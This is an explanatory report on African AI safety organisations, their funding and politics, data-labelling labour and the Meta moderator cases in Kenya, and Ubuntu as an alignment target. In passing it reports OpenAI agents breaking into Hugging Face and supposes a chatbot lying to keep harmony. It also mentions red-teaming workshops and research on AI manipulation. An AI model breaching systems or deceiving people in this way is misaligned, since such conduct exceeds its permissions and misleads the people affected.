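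At the launch, Shock said that existential risks were important but that researchers had paid far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and labour market changes in Africa (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). He also argued that the diversity of African data could be an advantage, because tools that cope with it may work more reliably elsewhere. That seems plausible for language and image systems, but it needs testing case by case.

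AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) splits the work into safety, or technical ways to make systems reliable, and security, or defending them against deliberate attack. In practice the Hub also does social research. One project holds "learning circles" with community organisations to identify how AI harms women and girls, and will use the results to build a classification and a register of cases. The register could begin to supply the counts that Orembo's argument lacks.

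The UCT AI Initiative lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. It also plans red-teaming workshops, where people try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Its *Impact & Outcomes* mentions at least six publications and "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries. It names neither the publications nor the countries, so these outcomes are probably the targets of a young project.

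### Policy, rights and language organisations

**The Global Center on AI Governance** is a South African organisation with a team of 13, and 2025 was its second year. It runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern AI. More than 150 researchers collected over 100,000 data points for the index's second edition, due in July 2026, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

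The observatory also added questions about AI to a national social attitudes survey, based on interviews with 3,095 South Africans aged 16 or over. About two-thirds of the population had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means. A public consultation on AI policy that simply asked for people's views on AI would therefore collect views mainly from the other third. The Center hopes to repeat the survey in other countries.

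**Research ICT Africa**, Orembo's think tank, is in Cape Town. Its *Africa Just AI Lab* centres on a "framework of inquiry", a tool for checking whether each stage in making and using an AI system protects human rights and the environment. The framework applies to policymakers, developers and researchers.

Research ICT Africa also has a three-month fellowship, with four places in 2026. Two of the fellows listed in *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* work at the kind of institution the research concerns. Emmanuel Kpakpo Brown is a biometrics officer at Ghana's National Identification Authority, and Simbarashe Knox Kaneunyenye works at the Zimbabwe Human Rights Commission. They may have access to information that outside researchers would struggle to get, but their jobs could make it harder for them to criticise their employers.

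**CIPIT**, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law at Strathmore University in Nairobi, concentrates on law and training officials. By its own account, it played a significant role in Kenya's national AI strategy, and two groups of policymakers and regulators have completed its four-month fellowship. CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence* also describes the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which the centre helped write and which was launched in September 2024.

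Ordinary open licences give a village radio station and a large technology company the same rights. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, users in developing countries can use and modify a dataset for free, but they must share the result under the same terms and keep the data within developing countries. Users elsewhere must pay royalties or provide some other benefit to the people who created the dataset. Everyone must credit the contributors. In 2025 a centre at Maseno University in Kenya became the first to use the licence, applying it to data in Dholuo.

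The licence could be difficult to enforce. Companies rarely disclose everything they used to train a model, and a group of Dholuo speakers would need evidence and a lawyer to claim royalties. The licence may work better with universities and smaller companies that want to be seen to comply.

**CIPESA**, the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa, has worked from Kampala since 2004 and began under a largely British-funded programme. It researches and campaigns on internet shutdowns, surveillance, privacy and online expression, and publishes an annual report, *State of Internet Freedom in Africa*. It started working on AI recently, but it has long experience with state surveillance, which the newer AI safety groups lack.

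**Masakhane** began in 2019 as a volunteer community of researchers working on African languages. Its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. Its early work included MasakhaNER, a dataset that helps software recognise names of people, places and organisations in ten African languages. It now also has an African Languages Hub. The hub's director, Chenai Chair, said in February 2026 that Masakhane was working on 50 languages.

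**AI4D**, or Artificial Intelligence for Development, is the IDRC and FCDO programme that connects many of these organisations. More than 150 people from its network met in Cape Town in October 2025. The programme supports research laboratories in fields such as health, farming, education and language. It also backs CIPIT's policy centre, as AI4D's *Developing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Africa* explains. Sources differ on the number of laboratories. At the African Hub's launch, an IDRC official called the hub one of 13, while Engineering News' *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation* called it the twelfth.

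### The network with India and Brazil

On 20 February 2026, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at an international summit in India. They were the Global Center on AI Governance from South Africa, ITS Rio from Brazil, two Indian organisations (Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras) and the International Innovation Corps, a University of Chicago programme that works in India. The Global Center's annual report lists 15 members in all. The three African members are the Global Center, Masakhane's African Languages Hub and the AI Initiative at the University of Pretoria. The network describes itself as led by civil society, but its members include a lab of the American technology company Cognizant.

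Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many Global South countries are unlikely to have their own AI safety institutes soon. Independent organisations work close to the clinics and government offices where people use AI, so they can find problems that laboratory tests miss. Her argument is close to Orembo's, but she also proposes that these organisations do the work.

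Digital Watch Observatory's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records plans for five projects:

- tests of how models perform in many languages;
- a classification of AI harms related to gender;
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better methods of evaluation, with a study of effects on jobs;
- an assessment of whether AI tools for health information help clinicians.

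The purchasing guidance could have the most direct effect. A health ministry may have no power over how an American company trains its model, but if it has other suppliers to choose from, it can refuse to buy a system that has not passed a test in the languages its patients speak. The risk of losing sales also gives companies a reason to care about the results. Amir Banifatemi, Cognizant's chief responsible AI officer, complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

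Because several AI safety networks were starting at once, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras wanted them to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that need work across borders. The Global Center, for example, is helping to classify gender-related harms for both this network and the African Hub. If the two share their results, the work in Cape Town could provide cases for the international version, and small teams would avoid doing much of the same work twice.

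The network has since announced a Global South AI Safety Report on how people build, use and maintain AI systems in these countries, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32*.

### How separate are the two groups?

The groups differ most in their starting points. ILINA tends to start from an AI capability, such as helping with biological attacks, and ask what it could do in the Global South. CIPIT and Research ICT Africa more often start from an institution or a right and ask how AI changes it. CIPIT also trains officials through its fellowship, who will probably return to their ministries, while the Nigerian groups train students for careers in a field whose main employers are abroad.

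However, the same people work on both sides. Abungu, the clearest example, runs ILINA, co-wrote the African Agenda paper with researchers from the Global Center, and has lectured at Strathmore Law School, in the same university as CIPIT, according to CSER's *Cecil Abungu*. He also advised Equiano. Gathoni Ireri works for both ILINA and the UCT AI Initiative, where she studies manipulation by AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. Claude Formanek was on Equiano's founding team and later managed research for AI Safety South Africa's fellowship while studying at UCT.

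Shock also connects the organisations. The UCT initiative he directs provided research positions for the cooperative AI fellowship, although he had said at the Hub's launch that existential risk already got more attention than other problems. AI Safety South Africa hoped its fellows' work would inform the Hub's research.

The African Agenda paper is the main text the two groups share. According to the event page *Reading Group & Discussion*, a reading group in Cape Town spent an evening on it at the same address where AI Safety Cape Town held its meetings. The page says the paper addresses "a common concern" in the community about how AI affects the Global South. So at least some people who came to AI safety through concern about catastrophic risk wanted to discuss the other agenda.

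The field is so small that a few people write the papers, advise the new organisations and sit on the panels. Agreement among the African Hub, the Global Center and the African Agenda paper is weak evidence of what researchers across the continent think, because the same people helped to produce all three.

### Who pays, and who chooses the questions?

The organisations that study advanced AI publish some of their finances on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money.

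| Recipient | Amount | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety South Africa | $134,000 | Britain's AI Security Institute | Research on how to test AI |
| AI Safety South Africa | $117,000 | Open Philanthropy | General costs |
| AI Safety South Africa | $100,000 pledged | Cooperative AI Foundation | 2026 fellowship |
| AI Safety South Africa | $30,000 | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 2026 fellowship |
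| Equiano Institute | $2,450 of $120,000 sought | Manifund donors | Starting the lab |
| ILINA Program | $79,950 still needed | Manifund appeal | Stipends of $12,000 each, and travel |
| AI Safety Nigeria | Little or none in a year | None | General costs |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. It also supported Abungu early in his career. The money in the table goes overwhelmingly to one organisation in Cape Town. That may reflect the quality of its work, but established groups also find it easier to win further grants.

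Receiving foreign donations costs money. AI Safety South Africa budgeted about $20,500 per fellow, including 8% for its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that accepts donations for groups without that status, and 2% for compute, although the company Lambda also provided processors. ILINA and CASA also rely on outside hosts.

The policy organisations get more of their money from governments. The Global Center names seven funders, but IDRC and the FCDO together fund all three of its major projects. The Center lists IDRC separately from the Government of Canada, though IDRC belongs to the Canadian state. South Africa's science ministry is the only African funder on the list. Britain announced in 2025 that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, which makes dependence on the FCDO riskier.

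The British government funds both groups. The FCDO supports the African Hub and the Global Center, while the AI Security Institute supports AI Safety South Africa. A change in British priorities could therefore affect organisations that disagree about which risks come first.

**The charge that funders set the agenda** has the most support in the cooperative AI fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation provided research oversight as well as money, and the funding appeal said that fellows would work on topics in line with the foundation's objectives. Donors who preferred other subjects could sponsor a fellow on a separate "wildcard" track, so donors largely decided which topics the fellows could research.

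Donors can also influence what an organisation chooses to emphasise. One potential donor whom Kgomo approached about Equiano replied that training African researchers was the only goal likely to have much impact, and only if it found people who could help prevent AI from killing everyone. He doubted that a lab in Africa was the best way to do that. Equiano's plans also covered African languages and economic effects, which did not interest him. ILINA's documents show a milder version of the same pressure. Its appeal to donors presents the fellowship as a way into work on existential risk, while its 2026 list of governance topics does not use the term. The two texts are for different readers, so the difference does not prove that donors changed the research.

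Company funding raises a sharper question about the Global Center's independence. In 2025 Google commissioned the Center to write a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, which are among the bodies that regulate Google. The work also included a white paper on cloud policy, and Google sells cloud services. Meta's public policy team commissioned a report on how governments in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey could align their AI rules. The Center's annual report discloses this work but lists Google and Meta as partners, not funders.

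The reply to concerns about foreign funding is that it can support priorities Africans set. At the African Hub's launch, Maggie Gorman Vélez of IDRC said that AI4D lets local experts develop their own solutions. At the same event, where British and Canadian officials also spoke, the keynote speaker, Chinasa Okolo, criticised "Western-centric approaches" to AI safety. The foundation Luminate paid the Global Center to study how technology affects workers, women and activists in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, and the resulting report calls for law reform based on their experience. These examples suggest that the funders did not want only flattering research.

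This reply answers the charge of censorship better than the charge of agenda-setting. Donors evidently tolerate criticism of AI companies and of Western safety research. But an organisation still has to choose questions that somebody will fund, and projects that nobody funds leave little trace. Volunteers avoid that constraint but get less done, as AI Safety East Africa's unfinished projects show. African public funding would help, though a group that studies police surveillance might be no freer if its money came from the interior ministry.

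Some funding decisions also leave African institutions in a secondary role. According to Engineering News, Britain chose J-PAL, a research centre based at MIT, and the consultancy IDinsight to run a £2.75 million programme to evaluate which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. The programme is meant to strengthen local research leadership, but foreign-led organisations will manage the grants.

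Careers also draw researchers towards institutions outside Africa. Adams became executive director of a research centre at the University of Cambridge in January 2026, while remaining chief executive of the Global Center. The Center's executive director, Fola Adeleke, has taken a post at Saint Mary's University in Canada. ILINA considers it a success when its fellows join leading organisations elsewhere. By Ageyo's argument, this could be useful because a Kenyan inside an AI company might influence what its models can do. However, a Kenyan regulator would still need someone to do the work in Nairobi.

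### Which organisations are still active?

Most of these organisations were active in 2026. ILINA accepted applications until 27 February. AI Safety South Africa held a workshop with Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab on 27 March and ended its fellowship in April. CIPIT published an outlook on East African AI policy, and Orembo wrote for Research ICT Africa after the UN dialogue in July.

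Equiano's current status is less certain. Its progress report describes helping the UN prepare for the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement. The Pulitzer Center's *Jonas Kgomo* still calls Kgomo the institute's director, but also says he is developing another project, Fair Work Kenya.

New organisations keep appearing. CAIRN, a proposed centre for African AI risk and governance, planned to seek its first funders at an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026. Its first project would examine how ready public services are to govern AI in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Rwanda, Ghana and The Gambia, with an interim memo due in December. If they agreed, donors who usually fund work on catastrophic risk would be paying for research on the public offices Orembo is concerned about.

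## Is the AI industry's relationship with Africa colonial?

Foreign money influences which questions African AI researchers study. Some scholars make a much broader charge, that the AI industry takes labour and data from Africa much as European empires took land and raw materials. The charge is strongest for the workers in Nairobi who read and watch abusive material so that others don't have to. It is weaker when scholars treat data like land or leave out the choices of African governments.

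### What the critics mean by "colonial"

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, distinguish colonialism from "coloniality". Colonialism was the seizure of territory, the exploitation of its land and workers, and direct control of its society. Coloniality is the unequal patterns of power in trade, work, language and knowledge that outlasted it. On this view, Google's relationship with Kenya could be colonial even though Google doesn't govern the country. The three, two of whom worked at DeepMind in London, wanted AI developers to use this history to foresee harm.

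They describe three patterns:

- **Algorithmic oppression:** automated systems continue the mistreatment of a group, as when facial recognition fails to detect Black faces.
- **Algorithmic exploitation:** companies gain unfairly from people with little power, whom they use as cheap workers or test subjects.
- **Algorithmic dispossession:** rules concentrate power and assets in a few hands. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows because they thought it ignored their priorities.

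Their main African example of exploitation is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They write that it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain, and that it chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. The dates fit Nigeria better than Kenya. Kenya voted nine months after Donald Trump's election and more than a year after the Brexit referendum, so the Kenyan campaign can't have been a test for those two votes, though weak laws may still explain why the company worked there.

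Marie-Therese Png developed the argument on her own two years later in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022). The paper describes a "paradox of participation", in which people from the Global South gain seats on AI committees while money and decisions stay where they were. Png therefore wants Global South states to challenge the rules as well as help write them.

Rachel Adams, who leads the Global Center on AI Governance, argues in *The New Empire of AI* (2024) that AI is widening the gap between those who benefit from it and those it subjugates. *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), the University of Cape Town's account of the book's launch, lists the continuities with colonialism: extraction, dependency, the sorting of people into categories, and an alliance between states and private capital. In her view, the new empire differs because it needs no territory. It works through data and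 computing power, and it reaches into everyday decisions and emotions.

Adams also links warnings about existential risk to the rivalry between the United States and China. Governments may well exaggerate a danger to justify controlling a technology, but rivalry can't explain all of the concern, because OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. Her critique also leaves room for Africans to work with the industry. She helped draft the African Union's AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum, and her Center has done work for Google and Meta.

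### What does "data colonialism" say companies take?

The best-known account of data colonialism comes from the communication scholars Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry. Arun (2025) reviews their book *Data Grab* in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*. Mejias and Couldry use the term literally. They think companies have begun a new stage of colonialism by turning ordinary life into data that the companies can own and sell.

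Arun and Png add labour, minerals and network fees to the list, and the journalist Karen Hao adds face data. Daily Maverick (2025) quotes her account of facial recognition companies from all over the world competing for a foothold in South Africa, where they could collect this valuable data.

| What companies take | From whom | How the value leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Records of daily life | People who use phones and apps | Companies store the data abroad, use it in their products and keep the profit |
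| Images of faces | People in South Africa | Foreign companies improve software that they can sell anywhere |
| Labour | Data labellers and content moderators | Workers get a wage, and the client keeps the trained system |
| Minerals such as cobalt | Miners in the Congo, including children | Manufacturers abroad turn them into hardware |
| Network fees | Internet providers and their customers | Providers pay more to reach popular content because the connection points are abroad |

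Cobalt mining most closely resembles colonial extraction, though much of the cobalt goes into batteries for phones and cars rather than into AI. Personal data resembles it least, because a company that copies a farmer's data leaves the farmer with the same information as before, whereas a farmer who lost land to a settler could no longer plant it. Users also get free services in return, such as maps and email. The complaint about data must therefore be about control and the division of profits. Png's example of African initiatives to tax big technology companies directly addresses the division of profits.

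Arun objects instead that "extraction" suggests data lies in the ground like oil, when somebody decides what to record and how to classify it. She compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring town without piers. A lender's database might have a field for an employer's name but none for a market stall, so a trader who repays every debt looks like a bad customer with no income. This harms her even though the lender has taken nothing from her.

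Taking internet addresses does leave fewer for others, since a network in Accra can't use an address that a company in Hong Kong is using. Global Voices' *The AI divide* describes how Cloud Innovation, a company founded by a Chinese entrepreneur, acquired nearly seven million addresses from AFRINIC, Africa's internet registry. The company leases them to businesses in China, Hong Kong and the Philippines. But an African institution was party to the deal, and Cloud Innovation is registered in Seychelles, an African state.

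### How workers in Kenya made chatbots safer

A language model learns from abusive text along with everything else on the web, so its developer needs a way to recognise that text. Poorly paid Kenyan workers labelled data to make ChatGPT less violent, sexist and racist, as Arun recounts. This kind of labelling usually works as follows:

1. The developer collects passages that may be harmful and sends them to an outsourcing company.
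2. A worker reads each passage and marks what it contains, such as hate speech, child abuse or nothing harmful.
3. Reviewers check some of the labels, because people may disagree about a crime novel or a war report.
4. The developer trains a second model on the labelled passages until it can predict the right label for new text.
5. The second model screens training data, blocks harmful answers, or lowers the reward for them in further training.

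The second model learns from examples, so someone has to read some of the worst text closely enough to categorize it. The model can then repeat those judgments for millions of users at very little cost. The developer can keep using the labels for years after paying the worker once, by the hour, to make them.

Arun points out that ChatGPT is unlikely to work as well in the workers' own languages, so their work may have mainly protected other people. She also counts the unpaid care that families give these workers as part of what the industry takes.

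Content moderators do similar work for social media, reviewing posts that users or software have flagged and removing those that break the rules. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, has done both moderation and data labelling. The Kenyan lawsuits concern people who moderated Facebook, so a judgment in their favour would not directly settle what an AI developer owes its labellers.

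### Pay and psychological harm

Three Sama employees said they earned $2 an hour, although business partners had proposed $12, according to TechCabal's *Kenya's new law to hold BPO firms liable for employee claims* (2024). If the $12 was a rate for the whole contract, it also had to cover managers, offices and computers, so not all of the difference was profit. Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage. Both statements could be true if the minimum wage was 50 cents an hour.

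Colonial governments often forced people to work, whereas someone who takes the best-paid job available has chosen it, even if all the options are poor. The Earthbound Report (2026), reviewing Madhumita Murgia's book *Code Dependent*, accepts that AI work has lifted people out of poverty and given them a steady income, at least for now. Mohamed and colleagues also acknowledge that this work can bring economic development and flexibility.

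A good wage doesn't resolve every complaint, though. Moderators question whether recruiters told them enough about the job, and without that information they couldn't weigh its risks. Fairwork, a research project that rates companies on pay, contracts, union rights and other conditions, gave Sama 3 points out of 10. Its researchers call work at that level barely decent, according to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*.

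Moderators told the Associated Press that they had spent hours at a time watching videos of children being molested and women being killed, without enough access to counsellors. Sama says it offered unlimited mental health support. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that a former university science teacher, whom it calls Wabe, described seeing his friends' faces only a few weeks into the job. The complaints have continued since Sama stopped moderating for Meta. One moderator said in 2026 that most of the group were getting worse and still had no treatment.

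More recent labelling work raises a different problem, the privacy of the people being recorded. In February 2026, Swedish media reported that Kenyan workers were labelling video from Meta's smart glasses, and that one had seen a woman undress after her husband left his glasses on a bedside table. Kenya supplied the labour, but the people who lost their privacy were users of the glasses and those around them, wherever they lived. An account of a powerful North exploiting the South therefore describes only part of this case.

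Mohamed and colleagues see a colonial imprint in where data workers live, since many are in former colonies. Most poor countries are former colonies, however, so the workers' location can't distinguish the effects of empire from those of poverty. Hao gives a more immediate explanation for data work in Venezuela, where people were educated, had good internet connections and had become desperate for work. In Kenya the colonial and economic explanations overlap, because British rule is part of the reason workers there can label English text.

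### The lawsuits against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleges poor working conditions and says Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. Sama called the accusations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to openDemocracy's *Facebook lawsuit in Kenya could affect Big Tech accountability across Africa*.

A larger group sued in March 2023. Most reports put the number of plaintiffs at about 185, although Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) gives 43. They say that Sama dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel, Meta's next contractor, refused to hire them. They also allege human trafficking and modern slavery.

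Meta argued that it had no activities in Kenya and had not employed the moderators directly. The labour court decided in 2023 that the cases against Meta could proceed. On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal agreed and called Meta's appeals "devoid of merit", the German broadcaster DW reported. But the same judges overturned an order that had suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators on salary, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The judges decided only where the moderators could sue, not whether their allegations were true.

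Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its expected rulings, allAfrica reported. One petitioner, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family. The April 2026 decision described in allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* was an order for a Meta director to face cross-examination, not a final victory for the moderators. The larger group's case was back in court on 19 October 2026, and its claims were still unproven, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

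Reports also disagree about which case a $1.6 billion claim belongs to. The Associated Press and DW say the moderators want that sum as compensation. TechCabal attributes it to a separate case over Facebook's role in the Ethiopian war, in which the petitioners want a fund for victims. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings.

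By outsourcing content moderation to Kenya, Meta gave Kenyan judges a reason to hear complaints about its platform. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, say that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court accepted their case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed it in December 2022. Sama stopped that work three months later. The court was due to hear arguments over new evidence on 12 November 2026.

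Workers have also built their own organisations. Former moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union after several waves of dismissals. The Data Labelers Association, led by Joan Kinyua, joined moderators in opposing a draft law on outsourcing (Nation, *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*). The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, supports them. In November 2026 it called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of the outsourcing industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

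Their weakness is that a client can leave. After Meta ended a contract with Sama, leading to 1,108 redundancies, some staff blamed colleagues who had talked to journalists about the smart glasses. Sama's management never linked the contract's end to those conversations, and PressAfrik attributes the story to talk among employees. Even if untrue, the story could discourage other workers from speaking up.

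### What the Kenyan government chose

Kenya's Business Laws (Amendment) Bill appeared in November 2024, less than two months after the Court of Appeal ruled against Meta. One clause makes an outsourcing company responsible for its employees' claims. The company may not defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from their work.

Read literally, the clause in the 2024 bill is harsh on Sama and does not mention Meta. The workers object to what a court might infer from it, because if the law names the contractor as the responsible party, the client can argue that it is not responsible. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) goes further and says the changes in effect free from liability Meta and any other company that outsources work to Kenya. That seems too certain before a judge has interpreted the clause.

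In December 2024 President William Ruto said that Sama had brought him its legal troubles and that "we have changed the law", although the bill was still before parliament. The bill's sponsor, Aaron Cheruiyot, said the industry had asked for the changes to make Kenya more attractive for investment, according to Kenyans.co.ke. The National Assembly passed the amendments on 19 August 2026, and in late September they still needed the president's signature.

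The government also argues that the bill would help workers. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, said in a speech reported by allAfrica that it would recognise remote and outsourced workers as employees and open up more jobs. In July, Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, called it "a good bill" overall but said it neglected people who work for outsourcing firms (The Standard, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*).

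An account that mentions only Silicon Valley would omit the Kenyan business groups that lobbied to keep responsibility with the contractor, the Kenyan politicians who wrote the clause, and the Kenyan judges who ruled against Meta. Adams can answer this objection, since she describes empire as a partnership between states and private capital. Colonial rule also depended on local allies. But if foreign pressure and local initiative both count as evidence of empire, it is hard to say what would count against it.

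Arun's own evidence adds to this doubt. She says companies everywhere use law to protect their business models, and cites California, where Uber and Lyft backed a measure that let them treat drivers as contractors. "Corporate imperialism", the term she prefers, fits both Nairobi and California. Kenya seems distinctive because its government badly needs jobs and is bargaining with a company that can move them elsewhere.

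### Who owns the cloud?

Png writes that companies from outside Africa own most of the continent's undersea cables, fibre networks and data centres. Many African countries had no national data centre in 2022, so sensitive information about their populations was stored abroad, for example in Ireland. Storing data abroad can give a foreign government legal power over it, and makes it harder for citizens to find out who has seen it or to enforce their rights. Foreign hosting can also create dependence, because a ministry that builds its software around one company's cloud tools may have to rewrite much of it before it can leave.

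Kenya's agreements with technology companies show how hard these risks are to check. Business Day found at least 12 publicly documented meetings, agreements and partnerships between the government and Microsoft, Google, Amazon, TikTok or Starlink since 2023. In a 2020 partnership, Microsoft agreed to provide cloud technology for farming services. A related chatbot, KuzaBot, sends farmers advice by text message and WhatsApp, and could carry advertising from advisers linked to seed, fertiliser and pesticide companies. Neither Microsoft nor the ministry would provide the full 2020 agreement.

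In August 2026 the authority that runs Konza, a planned technology city south of Nairobi, signed an agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS) covering training and the promotion of cloud technology in public institutions. Amazon says the agreement does not cover the government's use of AWS and involves no financial commitment. As described, the agreement does not transfer public data to Amazon, but officials trained on one company's products may be more likely to buy them later.

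Business Day also asked more than a dozen opposition politicians what parliament had done to oversee such deals, and none would explain. This secrecy is as much a failure of Kenyan government as a sign of foreign power. The constitution already requires fair and transparent procurement, and the lawyer Victor Kiamba says nobody can tell without seeing the agreements whether officials followed the rules.

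Chinese companies further complicate the colonial comparison. Png notes that writers describe China's Digital Silk Road, its programme of technology investment abroad, as anything from neocolonialism to an alternative to Western domination. SSRC's *Flows Before Borders* (2026) argues that today's rivalry does not fit the divisions of the early internet era. An African government with two suppliers can bargain with both, which few colonies could do, but it can also become dependent on both if one company runs its cloud and another its network.

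### "Ethics shopping" and the case for nationalising data

*AI "Ethics Shopping" and "Governance Shrinking" in Africa* (2024), by two researchers in Britain, Makuochi Nkwo at Greenwich and Muhammad Adamu at Lancaster, extends the critique to African AI policy. It uses "ethics shopping" to mean superficially adopting ethical principles as a political or business strategy that helps avoid real regulation. A company might pick whichever principles its product already satisfies, then present the list as proof of responsibility.

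"Governance shrinking" is harder to define. The term seems to come from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's "ethics shirking", which Mohamed and colleagues define as doing no more to protect people than the law requires. Nkwo and Adamu use it alongside "dumping", the export of unethical practices to places with weak institutions. They mainly argue that African governments mostly react to Western initiatives and rely on handouts from foreign states and technology companies, so their policies copy other people's priorities.

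The paper offers little direct evidence of imitation. It lists strategies from Mauritius, Egypt and others but doesn't compare their wording with European texts. According to the paper, Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, years before the EU's AI Act. Borrowing can also make sense for a small ministry with few specialists, if it changes the parts that don't fit.

Their main proposal is to nationalise data, which they call a kind of crude oil. They argue that public control would make data available for essential purposes and encourage companies to develop suitable AI from within Africa. Arun's objection that data has no raw form applies to the comparison with oil. The proposal also assumes that a state will use the data to benefit its citizens. In Kenya, nationalisation would give more power to a government whose technology agreements the public can't read. Png cites another reason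 for caution there, a lawsuit in which the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission alleged that the national identity system violated privacy and equality.

National control could slow African research too. A team building speech recognition for Hausa needs recordings from both Nigeria and Niger, and a team working on Swahili needs them from several countries. If each state owned its data, these teams might need permission from a ministry in every country. A large foreign company could afford lawyers to get that permission, or could rely on data it had already collected. Global Voices has already raised concerns that separate national data protection laws create complexity and fragmentation.

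Community control may avoid some of these problems. Arun mentions Hiku Media, a Māori project that records its people's language on their own terms. The Nwulite Obodo licence for African datasets follows a similar idea by requiring users outside developing countries to give something back to the people who created the data.

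## Whose values do AI models follow?

A community that controls its own recordings may still end up with a chatbot whose advice reflects other people's ideas about how a good son behaves or what should stay private. Developers have to choose what to align a model with, and Gabriel lists six options: a user's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can conflict even for one person. For example, a smoker who asks where to buy cigarettes has given a clear instruction that goes against his interests.

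When an AI model serves many people, its developer has to decide whose values count. Gabriel, following the philosopher John Rawls, thinks reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality no matter how much evidence they share. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't prove it to everyone, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who disagree. So he looks for principles that people can accept for different reasons. Human rights are his main example, because writers have justified them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

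People can agree on broad principles but disagree about what they mean. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including privacy and fairness, but that their authors interpreted those principles differently. The review also found Africa underrepresented among those authors.

### Ubuntu as a theory of right and wrong

Gabriel's candidate targets include an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds, which he connects to Ubuntu. Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical ideas in which a person becomes a person through relationships with others. The word comes from the Nguni languages of South Africa and roughly means "humanness".

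The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thought that writers on African ethics had described many customs but had no well-defended general principle to set beside utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. He proposed one in 2007 in *Toward an African Moral Theory*, and a revised edition appears in Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017). Metz starts from twelve moral judgments. Six of them, such as the judgment that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money, are about as common in Africa as in the West. He thinks the other six are more common in sub-Saharan Africa:

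- a group should seek consensus and not simply outvote a minority;
- criminal justice should aim at reconciliation more than retribution;
- people should create wealth by cooperating more than by competing;
- need should count for more than individual rights in sharing out wealth;
- people should take part in their community's life and traditions;
- people should marry and have children.

He illustrates the fifth with a study of nuns at one convent. After chores and prayers, the German nuns often knitted or sewed while the African nuns talked. The Germans thought the Africans lacked diligence, and the Africans thought the Germans cared more about practical matters than about people.

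Metz then checks which of six readings of Ubuntu best explains all twelve judgments. Ubuntu might mean respecting dignity, promoting well-being, promoting well-being without violating rights, developing one's own social nature, standing with threatened groups, or producing harmony. Most fail on particular cases. For example, if morality meant developing one's own social nature, someone who needed a kidney to stay alive and keep supporting others might have a reason to kill for one.

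Metz thinks harmony does best, and he defines it as shared identity combined with good-will. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we", include one another in that group, and work together towards common ends. Supporters of apartheid also shared an identity, so Metz adds good-will, which means wishing others well and acting for their sake. On his principle, an act is right insofar as it promotes shared identity based on good-will, and wrong insofar as it fails to do this and encourages division and ill-will.

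An instruction to maximize harmony would suit the reward-based training that Gabriel describes, but it might also lead a chatbot to lie to a quarrelling family to keep the peace. Metz recognizes the general problem and wants a restriction against using division or ill-will, even to bring about greater harmony later.

### From persons to AI governance

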